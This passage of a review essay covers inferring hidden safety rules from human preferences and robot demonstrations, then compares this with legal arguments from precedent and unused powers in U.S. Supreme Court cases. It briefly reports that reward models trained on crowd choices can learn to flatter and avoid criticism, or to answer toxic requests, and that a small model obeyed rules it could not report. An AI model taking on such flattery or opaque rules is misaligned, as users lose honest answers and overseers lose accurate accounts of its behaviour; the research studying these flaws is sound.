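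Robots trained with the plain model exceeded the limit in all three tasks, by up to 35%. Those trained with the dead zone stayed just below it. They also earned nearly as much reward as robots trained with the true costs in the goal and button tasks, but a third less in the push task. The dead zone made much less difference for three walking robots with a speed limit. One of these stayed within the limit even with the plain model, and earned more reward than with the dead zone.

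The proof supporting the dead zone shows that it raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but not that it raises the cost by the right amount. In the tests, δ = 1 worked best and δ = 2 made the robots too cautious. The method therefore adjusts δ during training until its predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share the annotators report. This requires accurate labels, and Li, Ruan and Geng assume that annotators never make mistakes.

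### Pooling people with different aims

Ordinary preferences mix everything a person cares about. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether a shared safety rule can be recovered from these preferences when the annotators want different things. For example, some people may want a robot to run fast and others may want it to stand still, but all want it to stay out of certain areas. Lin and Brown treat each person's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part that is −K for every unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

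If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any run with even one unsafe step, whatever their personal aims. When personal rewards are between -1 and 1 point per step and runs last 100 steps, K must exceed 200. Lin and Brown prove that a single model trained on unlimited preferences from all these people will also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

The pooled model is less reliable where people disagree. Earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, such a model ranks each option by its Borda count, which is the average share of people who would prefer it to each of the others.

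Suppose a dataset contains three answers to a question about an illness: a joke, a plain answer and a refusal. Sixty percent of annotators rank the joke first, the plain answer second and the refusal last. The other 40% follow a rule against joking about illness, so they rank the plain answer first, the refusal second and the joke last. Sixty percent prefer the joke to each of the other answers, so its shares add up to 1.2. Only 40% prefer the plain answer to the joke, but everyone prefers it to the refusal, so its shares add up to 1.4.

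The pooled model therefore ranks the plain answer above the joke, even though most annotators prefer the joke. If the joke scores higher on the known measure of quality, an observer will infer a rule against joking that 60% of the annotators do not follow. Without any refusals in the dataset, the model would rank the joke first and the observer would see no sign of a rule, so the inference depends on an answer unrelated to joking.

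Once the first group supplies more than two-thirds of the labels, the pooled ranking matches theirs exactly, and the rule of the smaller group disappears. Lin and Brown prove a general version of this. If there are T options, a group determines the whole ranking when its share of the labels exceeds

(T − 1) / (N + T).

N is the smallest number of options that the group ranks between any pair of options people disagree about. In the example, T is 3, and N is 0 because the first group ranks nothing between the joke and the plain answer.

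Lin and Brown's method uses each annotator's comparisons to estimate what that person wanted, and learns a separate behaviour for each aim. On a new task, the robot can only switch between these behaviours, so it keeps the safety rule they share. This is similar to the safe mixtures of Lindner and colleagues, but starts from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

They tested two versions of the method in six simulated environments. On a scale where a robot that ignores safety scores 1 for unsafe behavior, the two versions averaged 0.03 and 0.02. They earned 93% and 92% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety rule. Adding the pooled model's reward to the new task's reward, with equal weights, gave an unsafe-behavior score of 0.05 and only 82% of the reward. When people with one aim supplied ten times as many labels as the others, this combined approach did clearly worse, while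 the new method's results hardly changed.

Training with labels about safety alone, in the style of Safe RLHF, did at least as well as the new method on both measures, with a cost of 0.01 and 104% of the reward. Asking about safety separately is therefore still preferable if a developer can do so.

All the annotators were simulated. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the annotators' labels, the robots became less safe but earned about as much reward as before, so a developer who checked only the reward would not have noticed the problem. A small test with chatbot answers had similar results. The method never chose a harmful answer, but its task score was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a system that ignored safety.

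### Putting the rules into words

A penalty inside a neural network does not show what the rule is. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues try to write the rule down. In constitutional AI, developers train a model with a list of written principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from a set of preferences and looks for a short list of principles that a language model can use to reproduce those preferences.

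The method prompts a language model with each pair of answers and the annotator's choice to generate principles that would explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite answer. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either picks the answer that the principle favours or marks the principle as not relevant. The final list contains the principles with the highest scores, calculated as the number of picks that match the annotator's choice minus the number that don't. It leaves out any principle that applies to less than 10% of pairs.

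Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on preferences that followed three rules they had chosen, such as favouring cats over dogs. From 30 pairs, it often produced principles close to the real ones. In a harder test, they reversed people's choices in a standard dataset, so that the answer people had rejected was marked as the preferred one. The language model GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of these reversed choices on its own, but with 66% when given a list of principles learned from 65 other pairs.

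In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to name the patterns their method finds. They convert each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model gives each feature a name, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning against another of the same length.

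Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did, which suggests that they capture much of what decides people's choices. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the rest.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that people express from those that a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair obey a rule, the choices contain no evidence of it. Two of their datasets used the same annotator instructions but different methods of generating answers. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and often differed in whether they engaged with a sensitive question or declined. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different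 values, so the answers differed mainly in content. PRISM is therefore the better place to look for a rule about when to decline. Developers can check whether the answers differ on the rule they want to find before they pay anyone to label them.

Even an accurate list of principles does not determine every choice. If one principle favours polite answers and another favours short ones, the list does not settle which to pick when the polite answer is longer. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by counting one vote per principle. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Different language models gave the same verdict on which answer a given principle favoured 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time.

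Given the list, the language model reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using examples where those principles had failed. With these changes, the two ways of applying the list agreed 78% of the time, but the share of choices reproduced rose by only one percentage point.

An alternative to inferring principles from people's choices is to ask people to write them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses each method for half of its list. It scores the learned principles by how often they predict people's choices, but it has no such test for the written ones because they are not tied to particular pairs of options.

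### Which difference decided the choice

A principle that predicts choices may still not be the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues stress that they cannot show that annotators used the listed principles, and that several lists may explain the data equally well. Two answers usually differ in many ways, and the choice does not show which differences mattered, just as a forgone path that crosses ten unknown cells does not show which cells ruled it out.

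Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student prefers small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not include such common-sense assumptions. To add them, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, then condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition.

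In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. A model that could use only ten such dimensions to explain these choices predicted other choices by the same people better than a model with ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films.

Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could remove anything they thought was wrong. This improved predictions by another 4.5 points for the dilemmas but did not improve them for the films. They still preferred the corrected descriptions of their taste in films. A person's agreement with an inferred rule is therefore limited evidence that the rule guided their choices.

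Length is the best-known source of false rules. Suppose annotators value extra length as much as 4 points of quality, and the lower-scoring answer, of quality 5, is longer. Without any rule, and with 10% of labels flipped, they would prefer it 68% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a rule against the other answer is therefore 1.3, but an observer who ignores length would calculate 6.5. Adding annotators does not correct this error if they all share the preference for length. Pairs in which the lower-scoring answer is also shorter give better evidence. If annotators still prefer that answer, the ratio rises to 8.9, close to the maximum of 9.

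Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours overly long answers on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The principle applied to 97% of pairs and predicted the choice in 57% of them. They doubt that annotators follow it consciously. Movva and colleagues hold length constant, which rules out length as an explanation but could also hide part of a real rule that makes answers longer, such as a requirement to show working.

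A preference for flattery or reassurance is harder to remove because nobody can measure it by counting words. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often. A system trained on these choices could learn that it must not criticise. Reddit users, by contrast, tended to reward critical answers.

In the same dataset, answers that emphasised the environment won 34 points less often. Political hostility to the subject seems an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the subject was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn a false rule against mentioning the environment and apply it to questions where it is relevant.

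Some inferred rules describe the annotators correctly, but developers should not adopt them. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even when the request was toxic and the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model on the edited data. It picked the safe answer in 46% of test cases, up from 9% with the original labels. Random guessing would pick it in 25%. The model's other abilities did not get measurably worse.

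Developers often combine datasets like these, which recreates the problem of pooling people with different rules. Reddit and LMArena users reward flippant jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF, another common dataset, mark them down. People also differ within a single dataset. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues could predict an individual's choices slightly better after learning that person's preference between the two from up to 16 conversations.

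### Whether language models notice unstated rules

Language models also have to infer unstated constraints. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there too. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example to show why this ability is hard to test. A model that always favours the cautious option can answer many questions about hidden constraints correctly without identifying any of the constraints.

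The researchers therefore tested ten models on pairs of nearly identical questions, where the constraint applied to only one question in each pair. A model that understands the constraint should change its answer when the constraint disappears. Ordinary accuracy overstated the ability of all ten models and ranked them differently than scoring the questions in pairs did. The models missed some constraints and applied others that were not there. Instructions that had seemed to help mostly stopped helping under paired scoring.

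The constraints in these tests come from common sense, not from anyone's choices, but the same design could test constraint learning. The test could show a model a driver who skips a road that would save ten minutes, and a matching case in which the skipped road would save nothing. The model should infer a closure only in the first case. A model that infers a closure whenever a driver skips a road would get the first case right but fail the second.

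Asking a model which rules it follows is an unreliable substitute for watching its choices. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey five artificial rules when it wrote recipes. The model could obey a rule without being able to state it. The standard training made it worse at reporting its rules, and devoting 2% of the training examples to self-description did not fix this. The researchers tested only one model, on harmless rules about food, so the result may not extend to the safety rules of larger systems.

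## Precedents, unused powers and silence in law

Lawyers often draw conclusions from what people in authority did not do. If an agency has left a useful power unused for decades, its opponents may argue that it never had the power, much as the passenger concludes that the short road is closed. Courts accept some arguments from silence and reject others. But lawyers usually work out legal rules from past behaviour by using precedent, which starts from what courts did decide.

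### What a decision settles

Suppose a company sues a rival for misusing a trade secret. The company could point out that it took security measures and that the rival got the secret by deceiving it. The rival could point out that anyone could reverse-engineer the product and that the company had told outsiders the secret. Researchers call facts that favor one side *factors*. These four come from an example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025).

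In the first case to reach court, the company took security measures and the rival deceived it. The company wins, even though its product was open to reverse-engineering. Under the *result model* of John Horty, who studies the logic of precedent, a later case must come out the same way if it is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the winner and no factor for the loser that the first case lacked. A second company with the same two factors in its favour, and a product nobody could reverse-engineer, must also win. The first decision would not settle the matter if the second company had also told outsiders its secret, because the rival would have a new factor on its side, or if the second company had taken no security measures.

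Under Horty's *reason model*, the judge also names the factors that were enough to decide the case. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a decision in the result model shows only that all the winner's factors together outweigh all the loser's, while in the reason model it shows that the factors the judge named outweigh the loser's by themselves. If the judge said the deception was enough, the first decision also binds a later case in which the rival deceived a company that had taken no security measures.

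A court can avoid following a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means pointing to a relevant difference. Suppose the next rival also used deception, and the target company's product could also be reverse-engineered, but the company had taken no security measures and had told outsiders the secret. The court may find for the rival on the ground that the disclosure outweighed the deception, and both decisions can stand. If it instead said that the chance of reverse-engineering outweighed the deception, it would contradict the first decision, which ranked those two factors the other way round.

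The four factors can occur in 16 combinations. A complete rule would assign a winner to each, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. All but 168 of these are unreasonable, because they would let one side win a case but lose a stronger one. The table shows how many of the 168 fit the decisions.

| Decisions so far | Using outcomes only | Using outcomes and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 168 |
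| First case, for the company | 148 | 84 |
| Second case, for the rival | 128 | 31 |

As in constraint learning, each decision removes candidate rules, and the answer to a new case is certain only if all the remaining rules agree on it. Liu, Lorini and colleagues prove that a set of decisions is consistent exactly when at least one classifier (a function that assigns outcomes to combinations of factors) fits all of them and treats stronger cases at least as well as weaker ones. Chou and colleagues similarly tested their maps of forbidden cells by checking whether any map fitted the evidence.

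The court cases differ from the van example in two ways. Most of the narrowing in the table comes from the court's reasons, and the van's driver never gives any. A court's decision also partly makes the rule. Market Street was already open or closed when the driver set off, but before the second case no rule settled whether disclosure outweighs deception. The model of Liu, Lorini and colleagues has a separate value for such cases, in which the judge may develop the law in either direction. Someone who had predicted a win for the company would not have been wrong about a hidden rule, because there was none, and more data about past decisions could not have helped them.

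Conflicting evidence also means something different in law. If no rule could make two of the driver's trips both right, the observer has made a false assumption, whereas two court decisions may conflict because a court changed the law. In the example from Di Florio and colleagues, one company told outsiders its secret and anyone could reverse-engineer its product, yet it wins because it had taken security measures. Another company also took security measures, told nobody and was deceived, but it loses. A third case combines disclosure to outsiders, a product that can be reverse-engineered, security measures and deception. The first decision requires a win for the company in this case, and the second requires a win for its rival.

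Common-law systems resolve such conflicts by preferring the more recent decision of the higher court. In England and Wales, a county court's decision is not binding precedent, while the UK Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. A lawyer therefore has to know which court decided each case and when, whereas most constraint learners treat demonstrations as interchangeable.

Precedent also differs from the closed road because a judge who finds for one side doesn't visibly give anything up. The observer has no score showing that the other outcome would have been better for the court. Arguments about unused powers, however, do involve a forgone gain.

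### The candy maker and the sheriffs

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business methods. By 1941 it had forbidden about 120 candy makers to sell "break and take" packages across state lines. In these packages, chance decided how much candy the buyer got. Bunte Brothers, a manufacturer in Illinois, sold them only within the state, where out-of-state competitors could not offer them. The FTC ordered Bunte Brothers to stop. The law covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce", defined as trade across state or national borders. The agency argued that it could also act against local sales that hurt interstate competitors.

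The agency lost *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc* (1941) in the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the wording of the law, but he also noted that the FTC had not claimed the power it was now claiming for a quarter of a century. He accepted that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, but he treated the silence as evidence of what Congress had originally granted, because it came from officials "who presumably would be alert to exercise it".

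That phrase covers two of the premises behind the inference about the closed road, since alert officials want the power and know that they might have it. Frankfurter had evidence for both. Throughout the FTC's existence, the courts had let the railroad regulator control local fares and freight rates that discriminated against interstate traffic, so the FTC had a model for its argument. In 1935 it had also asked Congress, unsuccessfully, for express authority over transactions "affecting" commerce.

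Frankfurter also took the same silence as a sign that the agency could enforce the law effectively without controlling local sales. If so, the agency gave up little by leaving those sales alone. This weakens the inference, because forgoing an option reveals less when the option has little value.

Justice William Douglas, in a dissent that two other Justices joined, denied that the power had gone unused, since the agency had argued for it in court as early as 1921. Frankfurter replied in a footnote that the agency's lawyers apparently had, but that the agency had made no findings in that case to support the claim. Douglas also thought that even years of disuse would prove nothing, since officials may put off using a power for practical reasons. He thought the 1935 request showed only that people had doubts about what the law meant.

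Courts have applied the same reasoning to Congress. The Brady Act, a 1993 gun law, required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make reasonable efforts to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, objected that Congress could not order state officers to carry out federal law. The Constitution does not address the question directly, so the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Printz v. United States* (1997) began with history. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if earlier Congresses had "avoided use of this highly attractive power", there would be reason to believe that people thought it did not exist.

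The word "attractive" indicates that Congress gave up a benefit by not using the power. If Congress could give orders to the police of all fifty states, it would have a national workforce without paying for it. If it passed up that benefit for two centuries, that suggests an unstated rule against using the power, as it does when a driver never takes the shorter road.

The government responded by citing early laws that required state courts to record applications for citizenship, settle disputes about whether ships were seaworthy, and do other federal work. Scalia replied that these showed at most a power over state judges, who were used to applying the law of other governments. Some of the duties may also have applied only in states that agreed to them. The laws also helped his case, because they showed that Congress had thought about using state officials and had called on judges but not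 sheriffs.

He set aside newer federal laws that gave orders to state executive officers, dismissing them as too recent to show a tradition. A constraint learner could not do this, because it assumes that every demonstration obeys the rule and so treats a single use of a power as proof that the power exists. In court, the dispute is over whether the latest use broke the rule. The majority called the historical evidence inconclusive and gave most weight to the Court's earlier decisions.

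### Why Congress does nothing

Since *Printz*, judges have increasingly treated the novelty of a federal law as a sign that it is unconstitutional. Leah Litman, a law professor, reports in *Debunking Antinovelty* (2017) that every Justice then on the Supreme Court had joined an opinion that used this argument. She traces it to James Madison's picture of government, in which each branch pushes its powers as far as they go. On that view, a power that nobody had used would probably not exist, but Litman thinks Congress does not behave this way.

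A bill has to pass both houses and usually needs the president's signature. It first has to get through committees, scheduling rules and, in the Senate, members who can block it. About nine bills in ten die in committee. Over the thirty years before Litman wrote, Congress passed between 1% and 7% of the bills introduced. It is very unlikely to have thought that all the others were unconstitutional.

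These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the evidence from silence is. Suppose members introduce the same bill in every two-year Congress, and it has a 3% chance of passing each time if everyone thinks it lawful. The chance that it fails for forty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If Congress would never pass a bill it thought unconstitutional, forty years of failure give a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in favour of Congress having thought this one unconstitutional. With a 7% chance of passing each time, the ratio is 4.3. The calculation favours the courts' argument, because it assumes that somebody keeps proposing the law.

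Litman also gives examples in which Congress had no need for a law, or had a safer way to get what it wanted. The Supreme Court once decided whether the federal minimum wage could apply to employees of state and local governments. By the late 1980s, these employees made up about 12% or 13% of the civilian workforce. A century earlier, all government employees together had made up less than 1%, so Congress had little to gain then by regulating their pay.

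In 1883, the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War did not let Congress ban racial discrimination by private businesses. When Congress did ban it in the 1960s, the Court upheld the ban under the power to regulate commerce. Congress has had little reason since then to test the 1883 ruling. It would be a mistake to infer from this that Congress agrees with the ruling, because an unused option suggests a rule against it only if it would have been better than the option chosen.

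The history behind *Printz* has a similar problem. In 1842, the Supreme Court remarked that it might be unconstitutional to make states carry out the national government's duties. Nobody challenged the suggestion in a Supreme Court opinion for over a century. Litman argues that later Congresses may have avoided giving orders to state officers because they expected to lose in court. If so, the restraint that the Court cited in 1997 was partly a result of its own remark.

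Scalia himself had made the general objection in a 1987 dissent, ten years before *Printz*. He attacked the idea that Congress approves of a court's reading of a law if it does not amend the law. Members might approve of things as they stood, he wrote, but they might also be unable to agree on a change, unaware of the problem, indifferent to it or afraid to act. That case concerned a statute and *Printz* concerned the Constitution, but Litman thinks inaction is weak evidence in both.

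Defenders of the argument can point to the word "attractive". Inaction has many causes, but a strong enough temptation should overcome most of them, just as a driver who mildly prefers a sea view will still take the motorway if it saves an hour. Litman also rejects this limit. Even if it is sound in principle, a judge would have to estimate how much an earlier Congress wanted a power. Opposition from voters or state governments can make even a cheap and useful power unattractive to the legislators who would have to vote for it.

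A stronger reply is that most of Litman's evidence concerns Congress. An agency or a president can act without getting a bill through Congress, so the difficulty of legislating explains much less of their inaction. Litman limits her argument to whether federal laws are constitutional, and accepts that interpreting statutes may reasonably be different. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling concerned a president's power under a statute, so her argument doesn't directly cover it.

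### Half a century without a tariff

In 2025, President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and other tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs.

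The Justices did argue from disuse. In the part of his opinion that all six joined, Chief Justice John Roberts cites *Bunte Brothers* and calls the fact that no president had ever found this power in the law "strong evidence that it does not exist". The Justices also relied on the law's wording, on how Congress writes other tariff laws, and on the fact that the law treats imports and exports alike, although the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

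Roberts gave the fuller version in a part that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Presidents had often used IEEPA for other purposes, such as blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. They had also imposed tariffs on products from car tyres to washing machines, but always under other laws.

Those other laws are much less convenient. One caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days. Others cap them at 50%, or require an investigation, public hearings and a report first. The government argued that IEEPA had no such limits and that a president needed only to declare an emergency. Trump used it to raise one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week of imposing it, and to 125% the next day. If earlier presidents had the same power, they repeatedly chose to use the more restrictive laws instead.

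This is better evidence than the silence of Congress in *Printz*, because the presidents wanted tariffs, knew the statute well and could have acted alone. Suppose a president who had the power would have used it on one suitable occasion in five. After ten such occasions without a tariff, the likelihood ratio against the power is about 9.

Another possible explanation is that IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", mainly from abroad, and a president may have found it hard to describe imported washing machines that way. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis, which weakens this explanation. Presidents may also have preferred a law that was sure to survive in court, in which case they avoided IEEPA because they were unsure it gave them the power, not because they knew it didn't.

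Their choices were probably not independent either. Each administration's lawyers could read what earlier ones had done, and may have followed them without looking at the question again. If there is a 10% chance that all of them shared the same mistaken view, the ratio falls from 9 to about 5, and further occasions cannot raise it above 10. The choices of eight presidents may therefore be little better evidence than the choice of one, as with the commuters who learned their routes from one distorted map.

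One president had come close to using the power. In 1971, Richard Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on many imports under other laws. When importers sued, the government defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same words about regulating importation. A specialised appeals court accepted the defence in 1975. In the case about Trump's tariffs, the government argued that Congress had adopted this reading when it passed IEEPA in 1977. The majority answered that a single, expressly limited decision by a lower court does not give a phrase a settled meaning. Roberts added that Nixon's surcharge lasted less than five months.

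The six Justices all accepted the argument from disuse but disagreed about how to classify it. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett treated it as part of the *major questions doctrine*, under which the executive must show clear authorisation from Congress for extraordinary powers. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and two others, thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Gorsuch pointed out that she too had relied on the fact that no earlier president had read the law this way.

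### Points that nobody raised

Courts are much more careful about drawing inferences from their own silences. Suppose that in the first trade-secret case, a document in the file showed that the company had told outsiders its secret, but the rival's lawyers never raised the disclosure and the company won. A later company that had also told outsiders its secret might argue that the court must have thought disclosure unimportant, since it ruled for the first company anyway.

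This argument would succeed if the result model included every fact in the file. The first decision would then show that security measures and deception together outweigh both of the rival's factors. It would settle four of the 16 combinations instead of two, and leave 84 possible rules instead of 148. American courts do not reason this way. In *Webster v. Fall* (1925), the Supreme Court refused to treat earlier decisions as precedents on a point that nobody had raised in them.

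The refusal makes sense because courts depend largely on the parties to tell them what is in dispute. If nobody mentioned the disclosure, the judge would probably have found for the company whether or not disclosure matters in law, so the outcome is no evidence either way. Like the driver who has never heard of Market Street, the judge did not weigh the option and reject it.

A court may also see a question and decline to answer it. The majority opinion in *Printz* mentions a 1910 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement where state courts granted citizenship under federal law. The Court expressly did not decide whether states could be forced to take part, so nobody could cite the outcome as proof that they could. The majority in *Learning Resources* likewise declined to say what else a president may do to "regulate" imports, because the case did not require an answer.

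A court may also be unaware of an option because of timing. Di Florio and colleagues' model can treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, so that neither binds the other. The second court would have had no chance to read the first court's reasons.

Judges are less strict about the argument from unused powers. Litman complains that the Supreme Court has ignored whether Congress ever considered the kind of law in question. In a 1999 case about lawsuits against states, the majority relied on the absence of earlier laws allowing such suits, without mentioning that members of Congress had introduced bills to allow them. Those bills could support either side. They show that Congress knew of the option, which strengthens the inference from its failure to act, but also that some members thought the option lawful. Frankfurter's condition that officials be alert to their powers partly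 serves the same purpose as the rule about unargued points in precedent. A judge who applied his condition strictly would want evidence that someone had thought about using the power, such as the FTC's request in 1935.

### What a list leaves out

In another old argument from silence, courts often infer that a law naming some things excludes others of the same kind. Suppose a town's list of streets open to vans names the ring road, the canal road and the lane through the hills. A driver can conclude that Market Street is closed to vans, because the clerk could hardly have forgotten the main street and adding it would have taken two words. The omission of a track behind the brewery is much weaker evidence, because the clerk may have overlooked it.

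The inference has the same structure as the one about the expert's route. It assumes that the writers wanted the list to be complete, had the missing item in mind and could easily have added it. It is strong for obvious items and weak for obscure ones, and it does not apply to a street built after the clerk finished the list.

The six Justices in the tariff case argued that Congress would have mentioned tariffs in IEEPA if it had meant to give presidents such an important power. The law names nine things a president may do with imports and other foreign property, among them "investigate", "regulate", "nullify" and "prohibit", but mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The Justices also pointed to other laws that give presidents power over tariffs, which use words such as "duty" and usually set limits. The government could not name any law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.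 It conceded, for example, that the agency that regulates securities trading cannot tax it.

This comparison with other laws checks the writers' habits, much as an observer can measure a driver's error rate on roads known to be open. It is good evidence of how Congress usually confers a power to tax, though an earlier exception weakens it. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that a president's power to "adjust the imports" of a product included charging licence fees, although the provision did not mention fees. The majority in 2026 distinguished that case on the grounds that the older law also let the president take whatever action he thought necessary and that a neighbouring provision mentioned duties.

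A list excludes only what none of its words covers, and the hardest question in the case was whether "regulate" covers tariffs. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, thought the word's ordinary meaning could cover them, because a tariff is a rule that controls imports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in the main dissent, also read the word broadly. The majority answered that if "regulate" were as broad as Kavanaugh suggested, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". This argument depends on drafters avoiding repetition. But the same list contains both "nullify" and "void", which are hard to tell apart, so the drafters may have cared more about leaving no gaps than about giving each word a separate meaning.

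Whether an omission was deliberate often depends on bargaining that the text does not record. Litman notes that lawmakers trade support on one bill for support on another, and that a minority able to block a law can insist on a narrower one. If opponents had a power struck from a list in return for their votes, the omission was deliberate and a court should respect it, but an omission means little if the drafters never thought of the power.

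Drafts and rejected amendments can sometimes help distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight. When Congress has considered specific words and rejected them, courts are often reluctant to read the law as though it contained them. The rejection shows that legislators were presented with the option, but not why they turned it down. Some may have voted against the words because they thought the law already covered the point.
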